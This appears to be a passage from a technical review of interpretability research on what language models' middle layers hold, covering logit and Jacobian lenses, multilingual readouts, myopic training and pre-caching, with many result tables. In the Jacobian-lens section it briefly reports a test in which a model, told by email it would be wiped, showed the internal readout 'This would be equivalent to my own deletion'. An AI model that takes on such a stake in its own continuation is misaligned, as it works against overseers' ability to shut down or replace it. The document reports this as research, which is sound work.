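A model writing in French offers a natural test of what its middle layers hold, because the next token and its meaning can appear as different words. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, applied the logit lens to four models as they wrote in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. In one example, as Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in its layers before the model produced the French ones. Small grammatical words such as "du"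 and "le" did not appear in English first.

The researchers had each model write 720 sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the readouts. The figures for Mandarin are the cleanest, because hardly any words are spelled the same in both languages:

| Model | Mandarin words with an English stage |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55% |
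| Aya-23-35B | 41% |

Aya, which had the lowest rate, is the only one of the four models that officially covers Mandarin. The behavior therefore seems to come from the mix of languages in training, and a model trained on a more balanced mix might show less of it.

English readouts could partly be an artefact of the lens. The invited review notes that English tokens may have longer unembedding vectors, which would make their scores vary more and put them at the top of a ranking more often. Two experiments that change the model's output make this less likely to be the full explanation. Schut and colleagues steered the models towards a topic by adding a vector to their representations, and vectors made from English sentences generally worked better than ones made from sentences in the output language. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small". English "big"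 appeared in the middle layers, and when they swapped it for "long", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long".

English "water" just before French "eau" has the right meaning in the wrong language, and one could well call it a draft of the next word. These results are therefore little evidence against a next-token guess in general. They do count against the idea that each layer holds a rough version of the final distribution over tokens, since "water" should have almost no probability in the middle of a French sentence.

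### What the J-lens favours and what it misses

Because the J-lens can name only single tokens, it shows "blackmail" only as "black", and "photosynthesis" only as "phot".

Qwen's tokenizer has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, so a lens can show meanings that it might otherwise miss. On Qwen 3.6 27B, the reviewer and two colleagues found phrases meaning "what does this mean" in the readouts for ambiguous sentences, such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." The model normally recognised the pun, but when they pushed its vectors away from those phrases, it praised the nutritional value of eggs. The result is preliminary, and they chose the examples by hand. A model with an English vocabulary might do the same thing without any lens showing it.

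Gurnee and colleagues also built a lens that takes more compute and describes a vector with several short phrases, and tried it on Haiku 4.5. At most positions, the phrases were predictions of the coming text. For instance, one phrase after "for k" in a piece of code was the rest of the loop's first line. At punctuation marks and line breaks, the phrases were often comments on the situation instead. In a test where an email announced that the AI system would soon be wiped, one phrase was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". The lens may be biased towards predictions, because the researchers trained it partly on contexts in which the model was about to say particular words. Still, the difference between positions suggests that the same layer can hold a prediction at some tokens and something else at others.

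A more basic worry is that the J-lens is biased towards things the model could say. To get around this, Gurnee and colleagues derived directions for intermediate concepts without the J-lens, by averaging representations over prompts that imply the same concept. They then split each direction into a part that J-lens directions can express and a remainder. The first part had only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. This check is useful but doesn't fully remove the worry. It measures effects on an answer, and J-lens directions are chosen for their average effect on outputs, so one would expect them to do well.

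The J-lens's near-empty readouts in the first third of the layers could be a failure of the lens. Simple linear decoders recover the current token very well from the vectors there, so the vectors are not empty. Yan and colleagues estimated the lens's error at each layer of Qwen3-8B and found that it grew with distance from the output. This is because a single matrix has to approximate all the layers above, and earlier layers have more above them.

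An experiment on Sonnet 4.5 that didn't use the J-lens suggests that something does change at about 38% of the depth. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the embedding of a country's name with a blend of two countries' embeddings, then measured how close the resulting vector was to each country. In early layers, the vector followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% onwards, it was close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the proportions changed. This supports the boundary, but it leaves open whether the layers before it contain words that the lens can't detect.

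**Averaging.** Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average of Jacobians need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. They work out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v, in a version of the lens that counts only later positions:

‖ J_k · v ‖ = size × agreement across positions × agreement across contexts

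The size is the average length of the change that v causes in the final vectors. The two agreement terms lie between 0 and 1 and are high when these changes point the same way at different later positions and in different texts. Suppose one direction causes a change of length 10 that reverses at every other position, while another causes a change of length 2 that always points the same way. The first averages to about 0 and the second to 2, so the lens would show the weaker one.

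The J-lens therefore favours things that stay constant throughout a passage, such as its topic, over things that change with every word, such as the part of speech. This makes it less surprising that readouts in the middle band persist over many positions, because this kind of averaging selects such readouts. The averaging can't be the full explanation, since the same lens shows little persistence in the first and last layers. Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether there is a workspace.

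**Regression under another name.** According to Yan and colleagues, the J-lens may have more in common with the tuned lens than its construction suggests. Let y be the average of the present and later final vectors. If the representations h followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), the average Jacobian would be exactly the slope of the best linear prediction of y from h:

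J_k = Cov(y, h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

The J-lens would then also be a regression, with a different target. Ostrow and colleagues object that real representations are far from Gaussian, because a few coordinates are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The invited review also argues that the two methods differ, because a regression picks up whatever usually goes along with "basketball" by the final layer, whereas the J-lens measures the effect of a change to the vector that is too small to set off the processing that produces those associations.

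If the target matters, the choice of positions to average over should make a difference, but the evidence on this conflicts. Yan and colleagues built three versions of the lens for Qwen3-8B and counted the combinations of layer and position at which an expected intermediate concept was among the top ten words. The full lens averaged 18.7 per prompt. A version using only each vector's effect on the output at its own position averaged 17.1, and a version excluding those effects averaged 15.0. So in this model, the effect on the immediate output is enough to find most of the concepts. But the invited review interprets the tests on Sonnet 4.5 as showing that a lens restricted to one position is only slightly better than the logit lens, and that the J-lens gets most of its advantage from later positions. Gurnee and colleagues, however, describe their variants as fairly consistent.

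The reviewer's group reproduced the core claims on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but less cleanly. The layers formed four or five overlapping bands instead of three, and the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because the group made errors or because Qwen is a weaker model.

In an informal test on GPT-2 small and medium, the J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at every layer but one. This is weak evidence against the J-lens, because it also predicts the next token poorly in Sonnet 4.5, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. A more serious problem is that the J-lens also did worse than the logit lens on tokens up to five positions ahead. The test did not look for intermediate concepts, and no one knows whether models that small have a middle stage. The evidence for such a stage so far comes mostly from large, recent models.

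### What most of the vector may hold

The readable words explain at most a tenth of the variance in Sonnet 4.5, but this doesn't imply that the middle stage is a minor part of the vector or that the other 90% is not understood. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the J-lens selects can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. A few very large coordinates can also dominate the variance while carrying little information.

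Some of the remainder concerns the same concepts as the readable part. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's representations of various concepts when someone asked about them, and only 6–7% of the variance of a typical concept lay along J-lens directions. Naming the concept depended on that small part. When they swapped it for another concept's, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the rest.

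Much of the rest seems to be grammar and bookkeeping. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the representations and checked which of its features correspond to a few particular words. Not counting features that simply promote the next token, such features made up only about 15% of the total even in the layers where they were most common. The others typically track things like the loop variable in a piece of code or the first digit of a page range in a citation.

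Information in a model can matter a great deal for the next token without being a guess at it. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 continued a text whose lines were all about equally long, and it broke its own lines at roughly the right column. No numbers appeared in the lens readouts, and changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties didn't change the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same change altered its answer. The model evidently used the length in both cases, but it represented the length in a form the lens could read only when asked about it.

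Ordinary prediction seems to work mostly this way. The researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a range of middle layers, except those for words the model was about to say. On ordinary text, this changed the model's predictions little at most positions, but the strongest form of the removal brought accuracy on questions like the one about the spider close to zero. Most of what the middle layers hold could therefore serve next-token prediction even if they don't hold a guess at the next token.

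Information in a middle layer could just as well help predict later tokens as the next one. The record an induction head uses, that "Barack" came before "Obama", need not resemble a word the model might output, so all three lenses could miss it. A lens also can't show what a feature is for when it has several uses. For example, the tense of a passage helps predict both the next verb and later verbs.

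## Whether the loss at later tokens shapes earlier representations

A lens can show that the vector at "Obama" contains certain information, but not which prediction it is there for. One way to find out is to train the same model twice, once normally and once without the training signal from later predictions, and compare the two. Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine did this in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, the 2024 paper that named pre-caching and breadcrumbs.

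### The training signal as a triangle

A transformer uses the same weights at every position. To see where the training signal comes from, Wu and colleagues pretend that each position i has its own copy of the weights, θ(i). The gradient is then a sum over pairs of positions:

gradient = Σ ∂loss(j)/∂θ(i), summed over all i and all j ≥ i

Here loss(j) is the loss on predicting token j+1, and the causal mask rules out every pair with j < i. For the six-word sentence, the remaining terms form a triangle:

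| Computation at | Loss on "Obama" | Loss on "was" | Loss on "born" | Loss on "in" | Loss on "Hawaii" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Barack" | own | later | later | later | later |
| "Obama" | | own | later | later | later |
| "was" | | | own | later | later |
| "born" | | | | own | later |
| "in" | | | | | own |

The five diagonal entries train each position to predict its own next token. The ten off-diagonal entries train positions to compute information that helps with later predictions, so they provide the training signal for pre-caching.

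Myopic training deletes those ten entries and keeps the five. Position 5 can still read position 2 through attention, but the loss on "Hawaii" no longer changes what position 2 computes. Anything useful that position 5 reads there is a breadcrumb, or a by-product of weights the model learned for other positions.

Researchers have blocked the training signal from later tokens at different points. Wu and colleagues block it at the earlier position's representation, so a later loss can still adjust the matrices that turn this representation into keys and values. The model can therefore learn from that loss what information to retrieve from its representation of "Obama", but not what information to store there. Rofin and colleagues block the signal after the keys and values are computed, so a later loss can't adjust how the model computes them either. Their method is stricter, so the performance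 gaps measured with the two methods are not strictly comparable.

Shared weights also make it harder to define a myopic model. The weights that predict "Hawaii" at position 5 also produced the vector at position 2, so simply minimising the loss at position 5 would already reward preparation. Wu and colleagues therefore hold the past fixed. Write loss(i; φ, θ) for the loss at position i when weights φ process all the earlier positions and weights θ process position i. A model with weights φ is myopic if θ = φ gives the lowest possible value of:

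Σ loss(i; φ, θ), summed over all positions i

In other words, given the past it has, the model can't improve its immediate predictions. Two measures follow from this:

myopia gap = loss of the myopic model − loss of the best ordinary model

local myopia bonus of a model φ = the largest possible value, over all θ, of Σ [ loss(i; φ, φ) − loss(i; φ, θ) ]

The gap measures how much better a model can do with pre-caching than without it. The bonus measures how much better one particular model's next-token predictions could be if it stopped preparing for later predictions but could still read the same past.

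Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training leads to a myopic model under certain conditions. One condition is that the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum). Real transformers don't meet this condition, so the support for using the method on them is experimental.

### A task that rewards preparation

Wu and colleagues first designed a task in which pre-caching should help a great deal. At each position n, the model receives a random number x(n) and a coin flip z(n), which is 1 with probability p. It has to output:

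y(n) = z(n) · [ sin(10·x(n−1)) + … + sin(10·x(n−10)) ] + (1 − z(n)) · x(n)

When the coin gives 0, the model only has to return the number it just read. When it gives 1, the model has to compute the sum of the sines of the previous ten inputs. The sine of the current input never helps at the current position, because the sum includes only earlier inputs.

The transformer had only two layers. It could compute each number's sine in layer 1, at that number's position, and then collect the ten sines through attention in layer 2. Or it could collect the ten raw numbers at the position where the sum was due and compute all ten sines at once in the last feed-forward part, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

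Probes showed that the ordinary model computed the sines early. Before layer 1, a linear probe could find only x(n) in the vector. After layer 1, it could also find sin(10·x(n)), but none of the earlier sines. After layer 2, it could find the ten earlier sines too, all along one direction, as would happen if the model had stored their sum. The probe could not have computed the sine from x on its own, because x and sin(10·x) have almost no linear relationship.

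The losses, divided by p to make the rows comparable, differ greatly. A model that always outputs zero would score 1.26.

| p | Sines that are never needed | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | about 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | about 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | none | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The first row is perhaps the most surprising. The ordinary model learned to compute the sines even though, with p = 0.01, about 90% of them (0.99¹⁰) were not needed at any of the next ten positions.

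The vector after layer 2 still contained sin(10·x(n)), although that value is useless for the output at position n. So even the last vector can contain values that the model computed for later positions.

This experiment shows that the off-diagonal signal is enough for a transformer to learn to pre-cache. It doesn't show how often predicting ordinary text requires pre-caching, because Wu and colleagues designed the task so that a small model could hardly succeed without it.

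They found a less artificial case in multiplication. They trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to a length of five or ten. The extra zeros made the ordinary model more accurate and the myopic model much less accurate. A padding zero is trivial to predict, so the ordinary model could use that position to work on the product. Training didn't reward the myopic model for doing this, and the longer input probably made it harder for attention to find the right digits. This fits janus's expectation that a model will use easy tokens to prepare for later ones.

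### How much ordinary text rewards it

For natural language, Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models from scratch on 4.6 million sequences from MS MARCO, a web-search dataset, each cut to 64 tokens. To estimate the local myopia bonus, they trained another model of the same size that used the frozen ordinary model's representations of earlier tokens and was trained at each position only to predict the next token.

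| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic, reading the ordinary model's past | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, which means the myopic model gives the correct token about 11% less probability on average. Access to earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one, so the myopic model gets about 94% of the benefit of context without having learned to pre-cache. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small language models do.

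But that 94% is weak evidence of how much of the vector at "Obama", halfway up an ordinary model, is there because it helps predict "was". Much of the benefit may come from later positions attending to earlier words such as "Obama" and doing the remaining computation themselves, which a model can learn under either kind of training.

On a 100,000-token text from a collection of books, the myopic model had a lower loss than the ordinary one at the start of the sequence. It could use all its computation to predict the next token, and there was little earlier text to draw information from. It fell behind as the earlier text grew longer, and its overall loss was 4.77, compared with 4.67 for the ordinary model. The ordinary model does seem to give up some accuracy on early tokens to predict later ones better, as janus had claimed, but the reduction is small.

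Wu and colleagues then repeated the comparison on the Pythia models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. This is consistent with Caspar Oesterheld's point that a model with unlimited capacity would have no conflict between present and later predictions. The gap measures how much pre-caching helps, and a larger model may be able to compute more useful things in advance without predicting the next token any less well.

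The Pythia result is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 one because Wu and colleagues did not train these models from scratch. They started from ordinary checkpoints, which could already have learned pre-caching, and trained them further on 10 million sequences. This could bias the gap in either direction. Myopic training no longer reinforces features for their use at later positions, but it doesn't delete them. If a model keeps using them, the gap would be too small. If a large model relies heavily on them and needs more training to adjust to the new objective, the gap would be too large. Batch size also fell from 512 sequences for the smallest models to 64 for the largest, so the largest model took eight times as many training steps, though at a lower learning rate. These differences in training could account for some of the apparent effect of scale.

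The sequences in all these language experiments were also only 64 tokens long, so anything the model computed in advance could help at most 63 tokens later. Current models can process whole books. Since the myopic model fell further behind as the number of preceding tokens grew, longer texts would probably widen the gap, at least up to a point.

Work on models with a separate memory supports the same conclusion. *Focused Transformer* (2023) compared two methods for handling long texts, and the one that let gradients reach the stored keys and values predicted text better than the one that blocked them. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) describes a model that stores one vector for each sentence and reads these vectors when processing later sentences. Blocking the gradients from later sentences raised its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, from 29.8 to 35.0. This is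 a 0.16 increase in loss, slightly more than in GPT-2. The comparison with GPT-2 is loose because this model was trained on only 30 million tokens and has to represent a whole sentence with a single vector, which makes the content of each vector more important.

### What a small gap leaves open

A model can pre-cache a lot even when the myopia gap is small. The gap compares the lowest losses that two kinds of training can achieve, and two models can reach nearly the same loss in very different ways.

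Wu and colleagues split the gap into how much worse a model does on immediate predictions because it prepares for later ones, and how much better it does on the later ones. If an ordinary model does 0.30 worse on immediate predictions and 0.42 better on later ones, the gap is 0.12. The gap would also be 0.12 if the model did 0.01 worse and 0.13 better. In the first case, a large part of the model's computation serves later positions, while in the second, very little of it has to.

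The local myopia bonus helps distinguish these cases. In GPT-2 it was only 0.02, which suggests that the ordinary model loses little accuracy on the next token. But Wu and colleagues estimated the bonus by training a second model, which may not have found the best possible weights, so the true value could be higher. A low bonus also doesn't rule out preparation for later tokens, because a vector with room to spare could hold information for later positions with almost no effect on the next prediction.

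They also measured the two parts of the gradient directly, on saved checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Throughout training, the signal from each position's own next-token loss was larger than the signal from all later losses together. However, a small signal can still have a large effect on what a model learns if it keeps pointing in the same direction, as the sines in the first row of the table show.

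### Separate vectors for the two jobs

If the two jobs compete for the same vector, a model should perform better when each job has its own vector. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models with 53 million to 1.68 billion parameters, trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens.

In one setup, an identical placeholder follows every token, and the model makes its predictions only at the placeholders. It reads "Obama" at one position and predicts "was" at the placeholder that follows. Later positions can attend to the vector at "Obama" from any distance, but to the vector at a placeholder only if it is within the last 64 tokens. So the vector at "Obama" mainly stores information, while the vector at the placeholder is mainly used to predict the next token.

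The placeholders also give the model an extra step of computation for each token, which could help by itself. As a control, Monea and colleagues trained models that had the same placeholders but used them for both jobs. In these models, distant positions read the placeholders instead of the tokens. The table gives the loss on unseen text:

| Parameters | Ordinary | Extra step, both jobs together | Extra step, jobs separated |
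|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 3.107 | 3.086 | 3.065 |
| 131 million | 2.858 | 2.829 | 2.810 |
| 379 million | 2.648 | 2.611 | 2.591 |
| 831 million | 2.537 | 2.491 | 2.470 |
| 1.68 billion | 2.458 | 2.410 | 2.390 |

The separated models were best at every size, and their lead over ordinary models grew from 0.042 to 0.068. Monea and colleagues take this as a sign that separation will help larger models even more. But the separated models' lead over the control stayed at about 0.02, so the growth seems to come from the extra computation. The conflict between the two jobs looks real but small, and these results don't suggest that it worsens with scale. Most of the figures come from a single training run, although three runs at one of the smaller sizes confirmed the difference.

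Monea and colleagues also checked where the training signal goes. For a loss k tokens ahead, they divided the size of its gradient at a position by the size of the gradient from the immediate loss:

r(k) = ‖ gradient from loss(i+k) ‖ / ‖ gradient from loss(i) ‖

At every distance up to 512 tokens, the separated model had a higher ratio than an ordinary model at its token positions and a lower one at its placeholders. The design had moved the signal that comes from later losses onto the vectors that later positions read.

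In *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, Kim (2026) also gives the two jobs separate weights. One stack of layers, the state tower, processes the tokens, and a second stack, the prediction tower, reads from it and makes the predictions. With six layers in each tower, the model used as much compute as an ordinary 12-layer transformer and had the same number of parameters outside the embeddings. Its loss was 2.838, compared with 2.865 for the ordinary transformer.

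Letting every prediction layer read the top of the state tower lowered the loss further, to 2.801. This second gain probably comes less from reducing competition between the jobs than from letting even the lowest prediction layer use results from the top of the state tower.

Kim's probes are the most direct evidence of what the next-token target does to a vector. A probe predicting the next token from the top of the state tower had a loss of 4.8 to 5.4, about as bad as guessing from bigram statistics (5.24). At the top of the prediction tower, the loss was 3.5 to 3.7. So when the model makes its prediction in a separate tower, the vectors in the state tower never turn into predictions of the next token, even in the last layer.

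Kim also tested how well a probe could read the previous token, which an induction head needs. In a version with 12 layers per tower, the probe's loss was only 2.03 at the top of the state tower. In the ordinary transformer, it rose from 2.16 after layer 10 to 3.98 after layer 12. The ordinary model loses much of the information about the previous token in its last two layers, where it has to produce a prediction and attention from later positions can make little or no further use of the vector.

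The models also depend on this record. When Kim switched off the three heads in the state tower that attend most strongly to the previous token, the loss on words the model could have copied from earlier in the text rose by between 0.095 and 0.202. Switching off other heads raised it by at most 0.020.

The prediction tower also reads the state tower at the same position, so the loss on the immediate prediction still sends a training signal into the state tower. The models are also small, with at most 327 million parameters outside the embeddings. Even so, this is unusually direct evidence that the top layers shift towards the next token because they have to make the prediction in the same vector.

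In ordinary models, the conflict is extreme at the marker that opens every text. There the model only has to predict how texts tend to begin, while later positions use the marker as a place to put attention they don't need elsewhere. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that the training signal from the marker's own prediction interferes with this second role throughout training, and proposes leaving that prediction out of the loss.

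### Prompts that carry no loss of their own

Developers already leave out the loss at a great many positions after pretraining. To turn a model into an assistant, they fine-tune it on examples of prompts and good replies, and usually count only the loss on the reply. With r(1), …, r(m) for the tokens of the reply, the loss is:

L = − Σ log p( r(j) | prompt, r(1), …, r(j−1) ), summed over j from 1 to m

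Technical reports confirm that masking the loss on prompt tokens is common practice. Meta did this in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes counting the loss only on the assistant's turns. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), the code replaces every target in the system prompt and the user's message with −100, a value the training program ignores.

The same rule applies to agents, which use tools such as web search. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training, warns against counting the loss on tool results and retrieved pages. A model that learns to predict this text may start inventing a tool's output instead of calling the tool.

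Masking the loss on the prompt removes part of the triangle of training signals. Suppose the prompt is "Where was Barack Obama born?" and the reply is "In Hawaii". The columns for the prompt's words disappear, so the vector at "Obama" gets its entire training signal from the losses on "In" and "Hawaii". Of the prompt's positions, only the last keeps its diagonal entry, the loss on its own next token, because that token is the first one in the reply.

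What the top layer adds at "Obama" gets no training signal, because it affects only the prediction there, which no longer counts toward the loss. The keys and values that the top layer computes there still get a signal, because tokens in the reply can attend to them. Tokens in the reply get a signal from their own loss and from the loss at later tokens. *AlphaToken* (2026) works this out for supervised fine-tuning and for training on preferences between replies.

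Instruction tuning usually masks the prompt loss, but not always, and masking may not be the best choice. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, 2025) fine-tuned five models on three datasets with different weights on the prompt loss and the reply loss. Masking the prompt loss and giving the reply loss full weight never produced the best average score. In 43 of 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, the best setting gave the prompt loss some weight.

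If a prompt position no longer has to predict the next word of the prompt, one might expect it to do more for the reply. Gurnee and colleagues looked for this by applying the Jacobian lens to a finished Claude model and to its base version, which had only been through pretraining. In one example, a user mentions having taken Tylenol and says "all my pain is gone". They read the middle layers at the word "is", well before the reply begins:

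| Dose in the message | Finished model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg (normal) | safely, safe, maximum | pain, now, feels |
| 8,000 mg (dangerous) | unsafe, dangerous, WARNING | pain, now, feels |

The finished model seems to have evaluated the dose already, though this hardly helps to predict "gone". The same happened with nine prompts in which a user mentioned a recent death while asking about something practical. Both models expressed sympathy in their replies, where words such as "sorry" and "grief" topped the readouts. In the finished model, these words also ranked at or near the top while it was still processing the user's message. This happened much less in the base model.

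Gurnee and colleagues suggest that post-training repurposes the user's tokens for the assistant's thoughts because the model no longer needs to predict what the user will write next. The observation fits this explanation well but doesn't isolate the cause. Post-training removes the loss on the prompt, but it also adds a lot of training on replies, which might be enough to cause the change by itself. Because the same weights process every token, reactions that the model learned to represent while replying could also appear at the user's tokens as a side effect.

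Fine-tuning may not need much direct training signal at prompt positions either. Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, ran each full sequence through the model but let gradients flow back only through a small set of positions, typically the last 100 to 500 in causal models such as Llama-3-8B. Across models and tasks, this matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning in nearly all settings. The vectors at earlier positions still change under this method, because any update to the shared weights affects them. Pretraining had also already taught these models to store useful information at those positions, and a few hundred positions may cover much of a short prompt.

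A cleaner test of Gurnee and colleagues' explanation would fine-tune the same model on the same replies, with and without a loss on the prompt, and compare the readouts at the user's words. Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models that differ in this way, but they studied the models' outputs, not the contents of the vectors at the prompt.

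## Which features come from which part of the training signal

The myopia gap is a single number for a whole model, so it can't explain why the model learned a particular feature. Suppose the vector at "Obama" records that the previous token was "Barack". The model could have learned to record this because it helps predict the next token, "was", or because it helps predict a later token. In March 2026, Rofin and colleagues published a method for tracing individual features to the part of the training signal that produced them.

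A feature counts as useless for the next token if an optimal predictor of that token could do without it. Usefulness therefore depends on the position in the sequence. In a board game, the colour of a piece may make no difference to which moves are legal now but determine which are legal two moves later. A real model might still use a feature that is useless in this sense for its next prediction, because a trained network can compute the right answer indirectly.

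### Splitting the gradient

The method starts from one vector, h(i, k), and asks which training signals pass through it. It uses the stop-gradient operation, which leaves the model's output unchanged but makes training treat one quantity as a fixed number. Write g(j) for the gradient of loss(j), the loss on predicting token j+1, with respect to all the weights. Write s(j) for the same gradient when training treats h(i, k) as fixed. The difference g(j) − s(j) is the signal that passes through h(i, k). The full gradient then has three parts:

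direct = g(i) − s(i)

pre-cached = Σ [ g(j) − s(j) ], summed over all j > i

shared = Σ s(j), summed over all j

The three parts add up exactly to the ordinary gradient, which is the sum of all the g(j). When we add them, s(j) cancels for every position from i onwards. For positions before i, g(j) and s(j) are equal because the causal mask prevents an earlier loss from depending on h(i, k).

For a vector at "Obama", the direct part of the training signal comes from the loss on "was". The pre-cached part comes from the losses on "born", "in" and "Hawaii", insofar as they depend on that vector. The shared part is everything else, such as the loss on "Hawaii" acting through the vector at "in". This part can still change the vector at "Obama" because the same weights compute both vectors. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing.

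A model with one weight w and two positions shows how the parts combine. Let h(1) = w · 1 and h(2) = w · 2. Suppose that raising h(1) by one unit lowers loss(1) by 3 and loss(2) by 1, and that raising h(2) by one unit lowers loss(2) by 2. For the vector at position 1, the direct part is −3, the pre-cached part is −1 and the shared part is −2 × 2 = −4. These sum to −8, so half of the gradient on w, and half of the resulting change in h(1), comes from the effect of h(2) on loss(2), which doesn't involve position 1.

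By definition, the shared part is a remainder, and it includes more than circuit sharing in the strict sense. Attention in layer k reads h(i, k−1), so the loss at a later position can reach position i through that lower vector and bypass h(i, k). The split counts this signal as shared, even though it rewards position i for preparing information for later positions.

### Adding up each part's influence

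A gradient changes millions of weights, and most of these changes have little to do with any given feature. To measure the push towards one feature, Rofin and colleagues compare the model during training with the finished model. If v is the feature's direction, the mismatch between them is:

mismatch = ½ · [ v · h(i, k) during training − v · h(i, k) in the finished model ]²

The influence of one part of the gradient is the rate at which a training step along that part reduces the mismatch. Suppose the feature is 1 now and 2 in the finished model. If the direct part of a step raises it by 0.02, the mismatch falls by about 0.02. If the shared part of the same step lowers it by 0.01, the mismatch rises by about 0.01, so the shared influence for that step is negative. Over a whole training run of small steps, the three influences add up to approximately the mismatch at the start.

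This holds for plain gradient descent, but most developers use Adam, an optimiser that averages recent gradients and rescales the step for each weight. The researchers therefore keep a separate running average for each part and apply the same rescaling to all three, so the parts still add up to the actual step.

The procedure requires training the model twice. The first run produces the finished model, and linear probes trained on that model find the feature directions. The second run repeats the first exactly, with the same starting weights and data order, and computes the influences during training. The procedure takes too much compute for a large model.

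They also test each part of the training signal by removing it. Myopic training removes pre-caching. To remove circuit sharing, they use one set of weights for positions before some point and another for positions after it. The second set can still use the keys and values that the first one produced. With both changes, the first set learns nothing from the text after that point.

### Two toy tasks

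Rofin and colleagues first tried the method on two tasks with a vocabulary of three tokens. In Majority, a sequence starts with ten random tokens, and the next ten are drawn at random from whichever tokens were most frequent among the first ten. In Conditioned Majority, the second half consists of the tokens that most often followed "A" in the first half.

The feature of interest in Majority was the most frequent token so far, and in Conditioned Majority it was whether the preceding token was "A". Both features become relevant to predicting the next token only when the second half begins, because the tokens before it are random.

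They trained two-layer models with ten random seeds. The table gives the accuracy on the first token of the second half:

| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Separate weights for each half | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Myopic | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Myopic, with separate weights | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Majority doesn't require preparation, because a single attention head can average over all earlier tokens when the model has to answer. Conditioned Majority needs two steps, much like an induction head. The first layer marks each token that follows an "A", and the second layer collects the marked tokens. Myopic training never rewards this marking, and the myopic models failed to learn the circuit.

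Probes gave similar results for the first half of the sequence. Both features were least reliably present when the researchers removed both pre-caching and circuit sharing, and restoring either one made them more reliable. In Majority, the influence on the feature came mostly from circuit sharing during the random tokens, until the tenth token, where the feature first helps with the next prediction. The model apparently learned to count tokens because the count was useful for later predictions, and the same weights then also counted at earlier positions.

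On Conditioned Majority, pre-caching produced the feature, as expected, when each half had separate weights. The ordinary model, which shares weights between the halves, showed no clear pattern, and the researchers suspect that it had learned a less robust shortcut.

### Useful and useless squares in Othello

Othello is a more demanding test. Two players take turns placing tiles on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's tiles, which then change colour. Researchers train a transformer only on lists of moves, then check whether its vectors contain the tiles' positions. Earlier work found that they do. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all seven learn the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy on their measure.

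Rofin and colleagues divided the occupied squares by their effect on the next move. A square is useful if changing the colour of its tile would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise. The same square can be useful at one point in a game and useless at another, so they could use the same probe for both cases. They trained a six-layer model on 5.12 million random games and measured the influences for the 16 central squares at every fourth move. These are the 95% confidence intervals:

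| Part of the signal | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All together | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, as the theory predicts. The model learns their colours anyway, because the pre-cached and shared influences are positive. Judging by the interval midpoints, the shared influence is more than three times as large as the pre-cached one. The model therefore seems to track squares that don't matter now mainly because it uses the same weights to track squares that do.

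Probes recovered the useful squares better than the useless ones in every layer, and the gap widened with depth. The researchers think this is probably because the deepest layers respond more to the direct signal. Kim found something similar in an ordinary language model, where information about the previous token became much harder to recover in the last two layers.

A myopic version of the Othello model trained less stably, never matched the ordinary one and represented the board much worse. This suggests that pre-caching matters more than its small numbers in the table imply. Judging from the design, those numbers may understate its importance because they cover only the signal through one vector at a time, while myopic training removes all such signals at once.

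These results come from a single training run, and the influences at individual squares were noisy. The direct part seemed to become less important relative to pre-caching later in the game, but Rofin and colleagues say this needs more experiments. Useful squares may also be easier to track than useless ones for reasons unrelated to the loss, because they lie on lines where a capture is possible or nearly possible.

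### Models that merge boards with the same legal moves

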